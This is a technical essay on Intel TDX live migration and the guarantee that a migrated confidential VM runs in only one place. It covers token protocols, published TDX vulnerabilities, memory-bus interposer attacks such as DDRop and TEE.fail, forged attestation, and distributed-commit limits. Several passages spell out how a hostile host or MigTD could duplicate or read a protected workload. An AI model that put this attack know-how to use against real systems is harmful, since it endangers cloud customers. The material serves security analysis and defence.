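- It can deliver the two versions in the wrong order. If both are in the same stream, their position numbers reveal this. If they are in different streams, their epoch numbers do, because the host had to export them in different epochs. B's module starts a new epoch only when it has every bundle from the previous one, and then rejects anything older.
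- It can discard the newer version. Suppose A has exported 30 bundles before the start token. The token includes itself in the count, so it gives a total of 31. If one bundle is missing, B's module has only 30 including the token, and the import fails.
- It can hold back the old version until after the start token. By then B's module no longer accepts bundles that A exported before the token. It also accepts new pages only at addresses that are still empty.
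- It can replay a recording of an earlier move. The modules use new keys for every session, so the old bundles fail authentication.

The order of pages no longer matters after the start token, because the wallet's memory on A can't change. The host may then send the same page twice, for example once in a slow queue and again in a fast one because the wallet needs it urgently. Both copies have the same content, so B's module uses the first to arrive and rejects the second.

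### The commit point is on the destination

B's module checks the start token when the host delivers it. If the token is invalid, the import fails permanently. A valid token makes the TD on B ready to run, but the TD can't start until the host calls the commit function. If B already has all the memory it needs, the host can instead call the end function, which both commits the move and closes the session.

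In its September 2025 glossary, Intel defines migration commitment as a single act that forbids the source to run and allows the destination to run. In practice, the modules do this in stages. The pause stops the wallet on A. The start token prevents A from restarting the wallet on its own, but A can still get the wallet back if B gives it up. Only the commit on B rules that out, so it is the commit point in TDX.

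The decision therefore depends only on the state of the TD on B. From the "ready" state, it can commit or abort, but not both. A doesn't have to confirm the commit or know about it. In ConstMig, by contrast, the source resumes if it doesn't receive a confirmation in time, so a host can create a duplicate by discarding the confirmation. In TDX, a source that has issued its start token stays stopped unless it receives an abort token, so a lost message or a machine failure can leave the wallet stranded.

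TDX also supports post-copy, so the host can commit before it finishes copying the memory. A's virtual processors then remain stopped, and its copy serves as a store of frozen pages. If an import error occurs after the commit, B's module ends the session and leaves the wallet running, possibly without some of its memory. The same can happen if the host starts moving the wallet to a third machine too soon, because a new export ends the unfinished import. Either event may crash the wallet, but A still can't restart it.

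### Aborting before and after the start token

Until A's module issues a start token, the host on A can cancel the move by itself. A's module then returns the wallet to its normal running state, even if the host had already paused it. The module needs no message from B, because the TD on B can't run without a start token.

After such an abort, B may still hold most of the wallet's memory in a TD that the host hasn't removed. A later start token can't activate that TD. If the wallet moves to machine C the next day, A's module authenticates the new start token with a new forward key, and the abandoned TD on B has only the old one.

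After the start token, only B can release the wallet:

1. The host on B calls the import-abort function.
2. B's module permanently bars the TD there from running. The host can only remove it.
3. B's module issues an abort token, which it authenticates with the backward key.
4. The host delivers the token to A.
5. A's module verifies the token and lets the wallet resume.

The wallet loses no work, because its memory on A has been frozen since the pause. The host on A then has to undo the special settings the module applied to exported pages, which it can do while the wallet is running.

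B's module won't issue an abort token after the commit. The host also can't obtain a token first and commit afterwards, because the TD is barred from running before the token exists. If an error causes an import to fail, the TD enters the same state, and the host can then request a token for it.

One sentence in the April draft contradicts this by saying the TD on B can run after an abort. Intel's detailed description and its table of states both say it can't, so Intel most likely left out a "not".

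### The argument for the at-most-one rule

Intel doesn't set out a single proof, but its rules lead to one if three assumptions hold:

- Correct modules: the TDX Modules on both machines follow the state machine, and nothing else can run a TD or change its state.
- Secret keys: only the two modules and the two MigTDs know the session's keys, the MigTDs don't misuse them, and nobody else can forge a message.
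- One peer per key: only one TD on one machine ever receives the forward key, and the backward key that A uses comes from that same TD.

The argument for the wallet's move from A to B is then:

1. At the start, the wallet runs on A, and the TD on B is empty.
2. Only the TD on B can decrypt what A exports, so no third TD can continue from the wallet's state (secret keys, one peer per key).
3. The TD on B can't run until its module has accepted a start token and the host has committed the move (correct modules).
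4. Only A's module can create that token, and it does so only after the wallet has stopped on A (secret keys, correct modules).
5. The wallet has therefore stopped on A before it can first run on B.
6. After issuing the start token, A's module lets the wallet resume only if it receives a valid abort token (correct modules).
7. Only B's module can create that abort token. It does so only before the commit, and it bars the TD on B from running first (all three assumptions).
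8. If the wallet resumes on A, it can therefore never run from this transfer on B. If B has committed, no abort token can exist and the wallet can't resume on A.
9. If the host cancels the move before the start token, B never receives a token that it could accept. A later move uses different keys, so its start token doesn't work on the old TD either (correct modules, secret keys).

At most one of the two TDs can therefore run at any moment, regardless of how long messages take, whether they arrive or what the hosts do. The same argument covers any number of moves, since B becomes the source when the wallet leaves it. If the wallet later returns to A, it runs in a new TD. The old TD on A can still resume only with an abort token from the first move, which B's module could no longer issue after committing.

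The argument doesn't show that at least one of the TDs will run, because a hostile host can remove the stopped source at any time or never deliver the start token.

### What breaks if an assumption fails

The assumption about secret keys covers more than the confidentiality of the wallet's memory. The modules authenticate their tokens with AES-GCM, in which the same key both creates and verifies the authentication tag. Both MigTDs have handled the backward key, so either of them could forge an abort token:

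1. The wallet moves to B normally. B commits, and the wallet pays 60 to Ann.
2. A dishonest MigTD creates an abort token with the backward key, and the host delivers it to A.
3. A's module finds that the tag is correct and lets the wallet resume with a balance of 100.
4. The wallet on A pays 60 to Bob.

The forgery wouldn't require much guesswork. In Intel's June format, an abort token is 48 bytes long: a 24-byte header, 8 bytes of zeros and a 16-byte tag. Only the tag is hard to produce without the key.

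A MigTD that misused the forward key could instead forge a start token, and B would then start a copy while the wallet was still running on A. Intel's one-peer rule wouldn't prevent either forgery, because the MigTD wouldn't have to send a key to anyone else. A customer who reads a MigTD's code should therefore check that it only exchanges the keys and then erases them.

Breaking the one-peer rule can let the source run again, as well as create two destinations. Suppose A's MigTD sends the forward key to both B and C, but gives A's module the backward key from C. The host commits the move on B and aborts it on C. C's module correctly issues an abort token, A's module correctly accepts it, and the wallet now runs on both A and B. The modules can't detect the mismatch because they rely on the MigTDs to pair the forward key with the right backward key.

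Google and Intel examined the remaining assumption, that the modules are correct, in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*. A single error in how a module handles its states could break the rule. For example, a module that accepted an import-abort call after the commit would give the host a genuine abort token for a wallet that was still running.

### Firmware that rests on hardware

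TDX enforces the at-most-one rule in firmware. The TDX Module tracks the states, counts dirty pages and checks tokens. The processor runs the module in a special mode and encrypts each TD's memory and control structures with a key unique to that TD. A host that could bypass these protections and rewrite the wallet's state on A wouldn't need a token. A bug in the wallet could restart the source in Gu and colleagues' enclaves, but not in TDX, because a TD has no access to its own migration state.

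The firmware can change during the life of a TD, however, because Intel supports updates that replace the module while the TDs on the machine stay in memory. An operator can therefore repair a flaw without moving or restarting anything, but the module enforcing the rule may no longer be the version the customer checked at launch.

The state that keeps the wallet stopped on A is in volatile memory, as is the flag in Gu and colleagues' enclaves. If A loses power, it loses both that state and the key to the wallet's memory, so the host can't restart that TD. The host can still build a new TD from the same program image. This new TD has none of the old one's memory, and the tokens don't apply to it. But like an SGX enclave with sealed files, it could continue from an old copy of an encrypted disk unless the owner of the disk's key prevents it.

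### The June 2026 interface

Intel's June 2026 interface specification, published two months after the draft that describes these states, still provides functions to pause the source, start an epoch, abort on either side, commit, and end. Its epoch and abort tokens are separate message types, and everything after the start token has the largest epoch number that fits in the field. The protocol version is still 0 for both export and import.

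The June interface also lets the host bind a TD to a different MigTD, with a separate function to approve the change. Another group of functions belongs to an optional migration setup service inside the module, which uses a registered policy hash in place of the MigTD's hash. These functions appear to be the interface for the firmware extension that Intel proposed in November 2025 to replace the MigTD. If the setup service takes over the key exchange, a dishonest MigTD could no longer forge tokens, because no MigTD would have the keys.

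## Security failures that could turn a move into a copy

The argument that a TD can never run in two places assumes that the TDX Modules follow their rules and that each MigTD can recognise a genuine destination. Researchers have found flaws that break both assumptions. Most of these flaws let a host read the TD's state or let an untrusted machine pass as a trusted one. Either is enough to make a copy, even when the start and abort tokens work correctly.

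### Google's review of TDX 1.5

Google and Intel worked together on a review of version 1.5 of the TDX Module in the second and third quarters of 2025, and Google published *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* in February 2026. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, which Google had reviewed earlier. Of those lines, 8,034 define TD metadata, processor settings and the state tables that migration needs. The new code is part of the trusted computing base of every TD on the machine, including those that never move.

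The reviewers concentrated on live migration and on partitioning, which lets a TD run further virtual machines inside itself. They looked only briefly at the loaders that install the module, and they couldn't review the firmware that checks the platform's configuration because they didn't have access to its source code. They covered the firmware that stops the source and starts the destination, but left out the MigTD, the program that chooses the destination and handles the keys, because it "wasn't considered ready".

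The team did much of the work by reading the module's functions by hand, starting with the changes since version 1.0. They also wrote a toolkit, TDXplore, that can call those functions in any order on a real TDX server to test suspected flaws. Two conventional code-analysis tools found little. Google's language model Gemini was more useful, particularly for finding places where the processor might read forbidden memory while guessing which instructions come next. It analysed 97 functions in about five hours and produced some 200 reports, which the team spent three days reducing to 16 plausible cases. Intel had already fixed nine of these, and five were new flaws that Intel acknowledged.

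The review found five vulnerabilities in all. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and a severity score out of 10:

| Flaw | Score | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Full access to a migratable TD while a host imports it |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Up to 8 KB of the module's own memory, through malformed migration data |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | The module's memory, one bit at a time, from inside a malicious TD |
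| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Partial information about the module's memory, through functions that release a TD's resources |
| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Partial information about the module's memory, through the functions that bind a MigTD |

Intel fixed all five flaws in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module (the right version depends on the processor) and sent the updates to customers between September and December 2025. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its confidential computing customers.

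Some attacks failed, including one that relied on counter reuse. The module encrypts each exported page with a new 64-bit counter value, and the reviewers noticed that nothing stops the counter from wrapping around to old values. An attacker could then compare two encryptions of the same page. But the reviewers estimated that wrapping around would take about 2,285 years, because the module lets only one thread at a time work on a migration stream.

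### The gap in an interrupted import

CVE-2025-30513 is a design error in how the module tracked an unfinished import. A host can create a TD by building a new one or by importing one from another machine, and both procedures start with the same empty TD. A new TD may be debuggable, which gives the host access to everything inside it. Developers need this access for testing, and the attestation shows that the TD is debuggable. A migratable TD must not be debuggable, and the module checks this when it imports the TD's permanent settings.

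That import takes long enough that the module may have to pause it so the host can handle something urgent. But until the last setting had arrived, the module still classed the TD as uninitialized, as if no import had begun. During a pause, it would therefore accept a function meant for building new TDs, and this function could change attributes the module had already checked. The module didn't check the complete set of settings at the end, so a protected TD could be debuggable after the import.

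Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The module's check was correct when it ran, but the value could change before the module used it.

Exploiting the flaw required only a malicious host at the destination. The attack could work even if the source was honest, the MigTD was trustworthy and the customer's attestation check was sound, because all of these came before the import. Google's team demonstrated the flaw on a real server, using one machine as both source and destination.

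Intel closed the gap with a new state, START_IMPORT. A TD now leaves the uninitialized state as soon as its import begins, and the host can no longer use the functions for building a new TD. When the wallet moves from machine A to machine B, the TD on B enters the new state after it is created empty and before it starts receiving memory.

### Why readable state defeats a rule against copying

Once the TD on B was debuggable, the host could read the key that B's module uses to decrypt incoming data. The host already carries that data across the network, so with the key it could read everything A had exported.

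The tampered TD was not a usable duplicate, because the flaw also prevented it from receiving its virtual processors. But as Google's team pointed out, the host could use the decrypted data to construct another TD, or cancel the move and use the stolen credentials against the original.

The second possibility is more awkward for the wallet. The host reads "balance 100" and the wallet's signing keys, then cancels the move with a genuine abort token, so the wallet resumes on A. Only one TD has ever been able to run, so the modules have enforced the at-most-one rule as Intel specified it. But the host now has the wallet's program and memory in readable form and can load them into any number of ordinary virtual machines.

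The modules can only control TDs. Their rule prevents duplicates because encrypted state is useless without a module that will decrypt and run it. The rule doesn't work for readable state, which can be used without a module. A firmware update can prevent another leak, but it can't retrieve state that has already leaked.

Fresh attestation partly protects people who deal with the wallet. A copy in an ordinary virtual machine can't obtain a genuine TDX report, so a bank that demands one before every payment could reject it. This wouldn't help a digital mind, because its copy would be running whether or not anybody accepted its credentials.

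The reviewers advised customers to use the attestation report to check that migration was disabled until the fix was fully deployed. Even afterwards, the migration policy must require a fixed version of the destination's module, because that module contained the flaw. Updating the source machine does not protect a TD if its MigTD will send it to an outdated machine. Intel planned to follow the disclosure on 10 February 2026 with a "TCB recovery", which lets customers check by attestation whether a platform has the latest updates.

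### The earlier review by Microsoft

Import had already caused problems in 2024. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-month review of the same version of TDX, which examined 29 possible ways to attack it and confirmed six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration.

One flaw was circular trust. A customer learns from the attestation which MigTD can move a TD, but during a move, the record behind that attestation travelled with the rest of the TD's data, protected only by keys that the MigTD handled. A dishonest MigTD could help the host rewrite the record, including the hash that should have revealed the MigTD. A malicious TD could then pass as a customer's TD and receive the customer's secrets. It could also present itself as non-migratable, so customers who insisted on that setting were at risk too.

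Intel fixed this in version 1.5.05 by preventing imports from changing the hash. After a move, the attestation now identifies the MigTD that was actually bound to the TD on the destination.

Another flaw let a host attach a malicious MigTD to a TD that was already running and had passed attestation. The flaw relied on a feature for rebinding MigTDs, which Intel removed and planned to reconsider when it became necessary. The June 2026 interface allows rebinding again, and both published reviews predate that interface.

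The most severe of the four was a set of missing checks on imported data, which could corrupt the module's memory. Hania and colleagues scored it 7.9, the same as the flaw that Google found in the import procedure a year later. Both teams had the source code and help from Intel's engineers. Finding serious import flaws in two consecutive reviews is a good reason to tie any claim that the modules are correct to a particular version, and to expect more fixes.

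### Attacks on the memory bus

Intel can patch the TDX Module, but the encryption of a server's main memory is built into the processor. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), current designs encrypt memory deterministically, so identical data at the same address produces identical ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. An attacker who watches the ciphertext can tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is.

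Researchers watch the memory bus with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. An attacker also needs control of the host's software, which the machine's operator already has.

Two such attacks appeared in autumn 2025 against servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap only observed memory traffic, while Battering RAM redirected memory accesses. The device used for Battering RAM cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. Intel (2025) acknowledged that attackers could use either method to target SGX attestation keys. Battering RAM also affected AMD. The researchers got AMD's security coprocessor to attest a backdoored virtual machine as genuine, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025).

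On 22 October 2025, Keysight also wrote that these weaknesses did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to TDX. Six days later, Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail, an attack on both DDR5 and TDX. The poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer that hobbyists could build for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

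With it, they extracted the key at the root of both SGX and TDX attestation from machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Whoever holds this key can sign any SGX or TDX report, even for software running with no protection. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they recovered signing keys belonging to a program inside a confidential virtual machine. These are a customer's secrets, not the key AMD uses for attestation.

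*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent attack and the one most closely related to duplication, a rollback of individual pieces of memory. The attack uses an interposer built from $159 worth of parts to drop writes to memory, so the processor reads the old contents as if they were current. Encryption doesn't reveal this because the old data still decrypts correctly.

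In TDX's default integrity mode, the researchers used DDRop to switch a victim's TD into debug mode, the same result as CVE-2025-30513 but without a firmware bug. They could copy the TD's memory and then restore the original data, so that the TD kept running without detecting the change and its attestation stayed the same. They also gave a TD of their own the launch measurement of a trusted program. The module then signed a false report, so they didn't need to steal a key. This second attack also works in TDX's stronger, cryptographic integrity mode. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks could only read data from it.

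The record that keeps a migrated source stopped is also in encrypted memory. If an attacker could replace it with an older version, from when the TD was still allowed to run, the source might start again without an abort token. De Meulemeester and colleagues don't report trying this, but a design that doesn't detect when old memory contents have been restored has no obvious defence against it.

Software attacks have also broken AMD's attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one on third-generation EPYC processors that recovers the secret seed for the chip's attestation key. *Mior* (2026) describes another, in which a malicious hypervisor leaves critical memory protections uninitialized and can then read and change a guest's memory or forge valid attestation reports. These attacks matter more in an ordinary data centre than an interposer does, because the attacker doesn't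 need physical access to the machine.

### What the vendors replied

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, did not plan to assign them CVE numbers, and did not change its view after TEE.fail.

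Intel suggested two precautions. One is the cryptographic integrity mode on its newer server chips, which gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM, though DDRop has since shown its limits. The other is for platform owners to use certificates to show which machines they control, so that customers know whose building the machines are in. A complete repair would need new hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine in existing processors.

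Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. The vendors have a fair answer for some customers. *TEE Anchor* notes that an interposer is much harder to install in a well-guarded data centre, so a company that trusts its cloud provider's buildings and staff, and mainly fears hackers, still gets most of the protection it paid for.

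For the at-most-one rule, though, Schneier is right. The attacker in every migration design is the operator, who owns the building, employs the technicians and can open the server. If physical attacks are out of scope, the guarantee against duplicates doesn't cover an operator who spends $159 on one.

### How a forged attestation creates a false destination

In the migration designs for SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX, trusted software on the source has to decide whether the destination machine is fit to receive the program. It can only check a signed statement about that machine, because it can't inspect the machine itself.

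Suppose an attacker has extracted the attestation key from one genuine, fully updated TDX server. The attacker can sign a statement that an approved MigTD is running on an approved platform, when the machine is actually an unprotected computer running the attacker's software. The MigTD on A finds the right measurement, an acceptable security version and a valid signature, so it sends that computer the key that decrypts the wallet's state.

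The one-peer rule doesn't prevent this, because the impostor is the only peer. The tokens don't prevent it either, because the false destination supplied the backward key and can therefore produce an abort token that A's module will accept. The wallet then resumes on A while the attacker has a readable copy of it, even though every program on A has worked correctly.

One extracted key can endanger a whole migration pool, because the attacker can use it to sign statements on any computer. If the policy accepts every up-to-date TDX machine, the compromised server doesn't have to belong to the same cloud. Chuang and colleagues recommend narrower policies that accept only machines in a verified location or only particular processors. Alder and colleagues' SGX design similarly requires each migration enclave to have a certificate from the cloud provider.

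Such lists keep outsiders away, but they depend on someone, usually the operator, vouching for the physical security of the listed machines. A customer who doesn't trust the operator would need an independent party to inspect the site, and the inspection would have to remain valid for as long as the program might move there.

An attacker might not need to forge a statement. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS. His team tested seven ways of combining them. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine machine's attestation while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The affected products include Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. A MigTD, as Intel describes it, also combines attestation with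 TLS, but both sides attest to each other, and SC Media mentions no test of a MigTD. Google's team postponed its review of the MigTD, and any later review should include such a test.

### Live migration in commercial clouds

The migration flaws affect a customer only if the cloud can migrate that customer's type of machine. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record that live migration became generally available for new confidential virtual machines on 26 February 2024. Google's SEV-SNP machines became generally available that June and its TDX machines that September, so the February announcement almost certainly concerned the original SEV.

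Live migration of the two stronger types was probably not close to being available. AMD's Linux support for moving SEV-SNP guests was unfinished in 2024, and Google was probably not moving customers' TDs in mid-2025, since its own reviewers didn't consider the MigTD ready. This evidence doesn't show what Google, Microsoft or Amazon supported at the end of 2026. A provider could also introduce migration later on machines that customers already rent, so a guest's own attestation is a better guide than an announcement to what might happen to that guest.

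On TDX, customers can't forbid migration by themselves, but they can withhold their secrets unless the attestation shows the "migratable" attribute as 0. They should also check that the TDX module is version 1.5.05 or later, because an attacker could forge the attribute in earlier versions. On SEV-SNP, the equivalent is to check both the policy bit for migration agents and the guest's most privileged code.

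A guest that cannot migrate must shut down when the operator has to repair or replace the machine, and any state it needs to keep must go to disk, where the host can keep old versions. Forbidding migration also removes only the risks that come from migration. DDRop can still read a TD that never migrates.

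## Crashes and network partitions during the handover

Intel's tokens keep the wallet from running twice even if a hostile host discards them, but the wallet may then be unable to run on any machine. Honest operators face the same risk when a cable breaks or a machine loses power. In a network partition, machines keep running but cannot reach each other. Machine A can't distinguish a partition from a crash of machine B, because in both cases it stops receiving messages from B.

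### The two generals

Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, described the difficulty with a story about two generals. *Two-phase commit*, a set of lecture slides by Anderson and Woos, gives a short version in which the generals must attack at the same time, because an army that attacks alone will be destroyed. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may kill or delay. One general proposes dawn and the other agrees, but the second general doesn't know whether the reply arrived. The first general can confirm the reply, but then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived.

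Gray proved by contradiction that no fixed exchange of messages works. If some exchange did work, there would be one with the fewest messages. It would have to work even if the enemy captured the last messenger, so the generals could leave out the last message. That shorter exchange would also work, which contradicts the choice of the shortest.

The same reasoning applies to moving a program. Suppose a protocol guarantees two properties. "Never two" means that A and B never both run the wallet. "Never none" means that one of them eventually runs it, no matter which messages the network loses. Suppose also that neither machine crashes and both hosts are honest.

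1. Take a successful move, in which A stops, B runs the wallet and the network delivers, say, five messages.
2. Now repeat the move, but lose the fifth message and everything after it. The machine that sent the fifth message receives exactly what it received before, so it makes the same decision.
3. The other machine must also make the same decision as before. If B sent the message, B runs the wallet, so A has to stop or there will be two. If A sent it, A stops, so B has to run the wallet or there will be none.
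4. Apply the same argument to the fourth message, then the third, and so on. Eventually, B has to run the wallet and A has to stop even though the network has delivered nothing.
5. B can't do that, because it never received the wallet. No protocol can therefore keep both promises.

The proof doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so neither encryption nor attestation gets around it. Extra confirmations only make the chain of messages longer. Sending several copies of a message helps when the network loses messages at random, but a hostile host can discard every copy. A network that loses one message in ten at random will lose all ten copies of a message only once in ten billion attempts.

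The proof assumes that the lost messages never arrive. If the link returns and both machines still have their state, they can finish the move, and the wallet has only been paused. But the machines can't know in advance that the link will return. Anderson and Woos cite a result by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson that agreement can't be guaranteed, even if every message does arrive, when the machines can't know that it will.

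### Why two-phase commit blocks

Databases have a similar problem when one transaction changes records on several machines, and either all the machines must make the change or none may. The standard solution is two-phase commit, which was so new in 1978 that Gray's bibliography marks one earlier work as its "first (only) public mention". One machine acts as coordinator:

1. The coordinator asks every participant to vote.
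2. A participant that votes no can abort immediately. One that votes yes promises to accept whatever the coordinator decides.
3. If all the votes are yes, the coordinator decides to commit. Otherwise it decides to abort. It then informs everyone who voted yes.

If the coordinator stops responding after the vote, a participant that voted yes is stuck. It can't commit, because another participant may have voted no, and it can't abort, because the coordinator may have told the others to commit. In this situation, called blocking, a process may wait for a message that never arrives, as lecture notes from the University of Washington point out.

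A TDX migration works much like a two-phase commit with one participant. A's start token is its yes vote, and B is the coordinator that decides whether to commit. A can cancel the move by itself until it makes the token, after which it has to wait for B's decision.

Databases can recover from crashes more easily than TDX Modules can. *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1979) describes an algorithm for reliably storing data spread over several machines. Such systems keep their votes and decisions on disk, so a coordinator can restart, look up its decision and release the participants. TDX Modules don't keep these records on disk, so if B loses power, it loses the decision that A is waiting for.

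### One migration, seven failures

Intel requires both machines to stay running during a migration. It specifies how to abort a move but doesn't detail what happens if a machine crashes halfway, so many of the outcomes below are inferences from Intel's rules. In the table, "the wallet" means the contents of the wallet's memory. The outcomes are for a wallet with no copy saved elsewhere.

| Failure | Who may run | Way to recover | What can be lost for good |
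|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails before the pause | A | The host on A cancels the move | The wallet, if A crashes (inferred) |
| The link fails after the pause | Neither, until the host on A cancels | The host on A cancels, and the wallet resumes there | The wallet, if A crashes (inferred) |
| A makes the start token, but B doesn't receive it | Neither | The host sends the token again (inferred), or B aborts and A resumes | The wallet, if B crashes, or if A crashes with the only copy of the token (inferred) |
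| B accepts the start token, but its host hasn't committed | Neither | The host on B commits, or B aborts and A resumes | The wallet, if B crashes (inferred) |
| B aborts, but the abort token gets lost | Neither | The host sends the token again, or gets another from B (inferred) | The wallet, if A crashes, or if B crashes before the host has another token (inferred) |
| B commits, but A doesn't know | B | Nothing to repair | The wallet, if B crashes (inferred) |
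| A crashes during post-copy | B | The host supplies encrypted pages that it saved elsewhere (inferred) | Any page that only A had (inferred) |

A broken link does no lasting harm if it happens before A sends the start token. B may already have nearly all of the wallet's memory by then, but that copy can't serve as a backup if A crashes, because B can't start without the token and A can no longer make one.

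If B crashes after the start token, the wallet can be lost even though A still has an intact copy, because only B could have issued the abort token that A needs. Intel doesn't let a MigTD write a new migration key while the source is paused or waiting after the start token, so a replacement for B can't issue an abort token that A would accept. The host can't export the wallet to a third machine either, because a new export has to start from a TD that is allowed to run, so it can only delete A's copy.

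A's module has to keep the wallet stopped even if B crashed before the commit and the wallet never ran there. A would have received the same messages if B had crashed a second after the commit, when the wallet had already paid Ann, so the module can't distinguish the two cases. If it let the wallet resume, the payment to Ann would disappear from the balance in the second case.

A crash of A after the start token may be easier to survive. The host has the token and the encrypted memory as ordinary data, and B's module doesn't need to contact A at any step of the import. If the host has already copied everything off A, it could probably complete the move on B. But Intel expects both machines to be up, so an operator shouldn't count on this without testing it.

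The abort token is also ordinary data, so the host should keep a copy until the wallet has resumed on A. According to Intel, the abort function aborts the import "if not already aborted" and produces a token, which suggests the host can call it again to get a replacement. That works only while the failed TD still exists on B, so an automatic clean-up program that deletes failed imports straight away could strand the wallet on A.

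With post-copy, the wallet is already running on B while some of its memory is still on A. If A crashes, the wallet continues until it needs a missing page, and then the processor stops it. If 2 GB remain at the commit and the link carries 10 gigabits per second, the wallet depends on both machines for at least 1.6 seconds. Intel suggests that A's host may keep a copy of each encrypted page until B confirms that it has arrived, or export the page again on request. Only saved copies could survive a crash of A, and only if the host stores them on another machine.

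Sending all the memory before the commit avoids this risk but keeps the wallet stopped for longer. The longer pause is usually better if the wallet has pages that must not be lost.

### Waiting, or resuming after a timeout

TDX waits by default after the start token. Waiting never creates a duplicate, and it works well for a partition that ends within minutes or hours, except that some network connections may have timed out. But if B has been destroyed, A will wait forever.

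Operators are likely to want a time limit. Suppose A's module allowed the wallet to resume after 30 seconds without news from B:

1. At 12:00:00, A makes the start token with "balance 100" in the wallet.
2. At 12:00:01, B accepts the token and commits. The link fails before B can report this.
3. At 12:00:10, the wallet on B pays 60 to Ann.
4. At 12:00:30, the wallet resumes on A, still with a balance of 100, and pays 60 to Bob.

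Both wallets are now running. A one-hour limit would only delay the duplicate, because a partition can last longer than that and a hostile host can prolong it indefinitely. ConstMig has this flaw, and TALOS, from Vasileaidis and colleagues, may have it too.

A machine can safely time out only while it can still decide whether the handover goes ahead. A can give up before it makes the start token, and B can give up before it commits. A deadline for B's commit doesn't help A, because A can't tell whether B met it.

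### Permission that expires

Another option is a lease, permission to run for a limited time. The program has to keep renewing it, and stops if it can't. If a machine goes silent, whoever grants the leases doesn't need a reply and can wait until the machine's lease must have expired.

Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, use leases backed by trusted hardware to control how many instances of a program can start. They present this as a less resource-intensive defence against forks than making every instance solve a cryptographic puzzle. They combine it with rollback detection, and say their system automatically protects applications such as a popular database.

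Clocks can be wrong, so the grantor of a lease must wait longer than the lease's stated length before giving permission to B. Suppose the wallet on A has permission for 10 seconds, and every clock may be wrong by up to 1%. If A's clock is slow, the wallet may run for 10 / 0.99, or about 10.10 seconds. If the grantor's clock is also fast, the grantor must count 10.10 × 1.01, or about 10.20 seconds, before it can safely give permission to B. The wallet should also start counting when it requests the lease, not when the reply arrives, because the reply may be delayed.

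This calculation fails if the host can slow the clock. Intel's trusted time for SGX came from the same service as its counters, so servers don't have it either. An enclave can query a remote time server, but the host can delay the reply. The enclave's clock then runs behind the real time, and the enclave keeps running after its lease has expired.

A program that checks its own deadline can still act after it, even with a perfect clock. The wallet might read the time, find one second left and prepare a payment, and the host might then suspend it for a minute. When the wallet resumes, it sends the payment without checking again. To rule this out, something that controls the processor has to prevent the program from running after the deadline. In TDX this would be the TDX module, but Intel's migration functions don't include a deadline.

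Leases also don't prevent rollback. Suppose B receives a lease, pays 60 to Ann and then loses contact. B stops when the lease expires, and the grantor lets A resume from the memory that A froze before the move. Only one copy of the wallet has run at a time, but the copy on A has 100 to spend again. The grantor therefore has to record whether B ever ran the wallet, as well as when B's lease ends.

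### A third party that records the current holder

A record on a third machine can resolve the uncertainty that leaves A stuck. Suppose the wallet has a numbered ledger, and entry 7 reads "A holds the wallet". The ledger accepts only one entry 8. After A has stopped the wallet and B has received its state, each machine runs the wallet only if it gets proof that entry 8 names it.

1. B tries to add "B holds the wallet" as entry 8.
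2. If A hears nothing for 30 seconds, it tries to add "A holds the wallet" as entry 8.
3. The ledger accepts whichever claim reaches it first. The other machine finds that entry 8 already exists, and stays stopped.

A can now use a timeout safely, because it must win entry 8 before it resumes. If B crashes before making its claim, the wallet resumes on A and nothing is lost. If B crashes after making its claim, the wallet is lost, but that can happen to any program with only one running instance. The move adds little further risk as long as the ledger is available.

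The difficulty is keeping the ledger available. Brandenburger and colleagues object that a central service becomes another single point of failure if a program must contact it for every request. The ledger must also be trustworthy, because if it accepted two different entries numbered 8, it would create two wallets.

*TEEnder* (Guerreiro, Moura and Silva, 2020) moves SGX enclaves by encrypting and decrypting their data with keys generated by hardware security modules (HSMs), which are protected devices that store keys and use them on request. The paper reports faster migration for large enclaves and for several moves at once. The design doesn't rely on the security of remote attestation, which is an advantage now that researchers have extracted SGX attestation keys.

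An HSM that only decrypts data would decrypt it for two destinations, so an HSM acting as a ledger must also record which machine holds the program and reject requests from any other. With a single HSM, no move can finish while it is down. Adding a second HSM with the same keys solves this only if both always have the same record of the current holder. If the link between them fails, the two HSMs face the same two generals problem as the source and destination.

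Three or more machines can avoid this by majority vote. The Morning Paper's *Consensus on Transaction Commit* (2016) summarises work in which Gray and Leslie Lamport showed that two-phase commit is a special case of consensus, the general problem of getting machines to agree on one value. Two-phase commit blocks when the coordinator fails, but a consensus algorithm with 2F + 1 machines can continue after F of them fail, so three machines tolerate one failure and five tolerate two.

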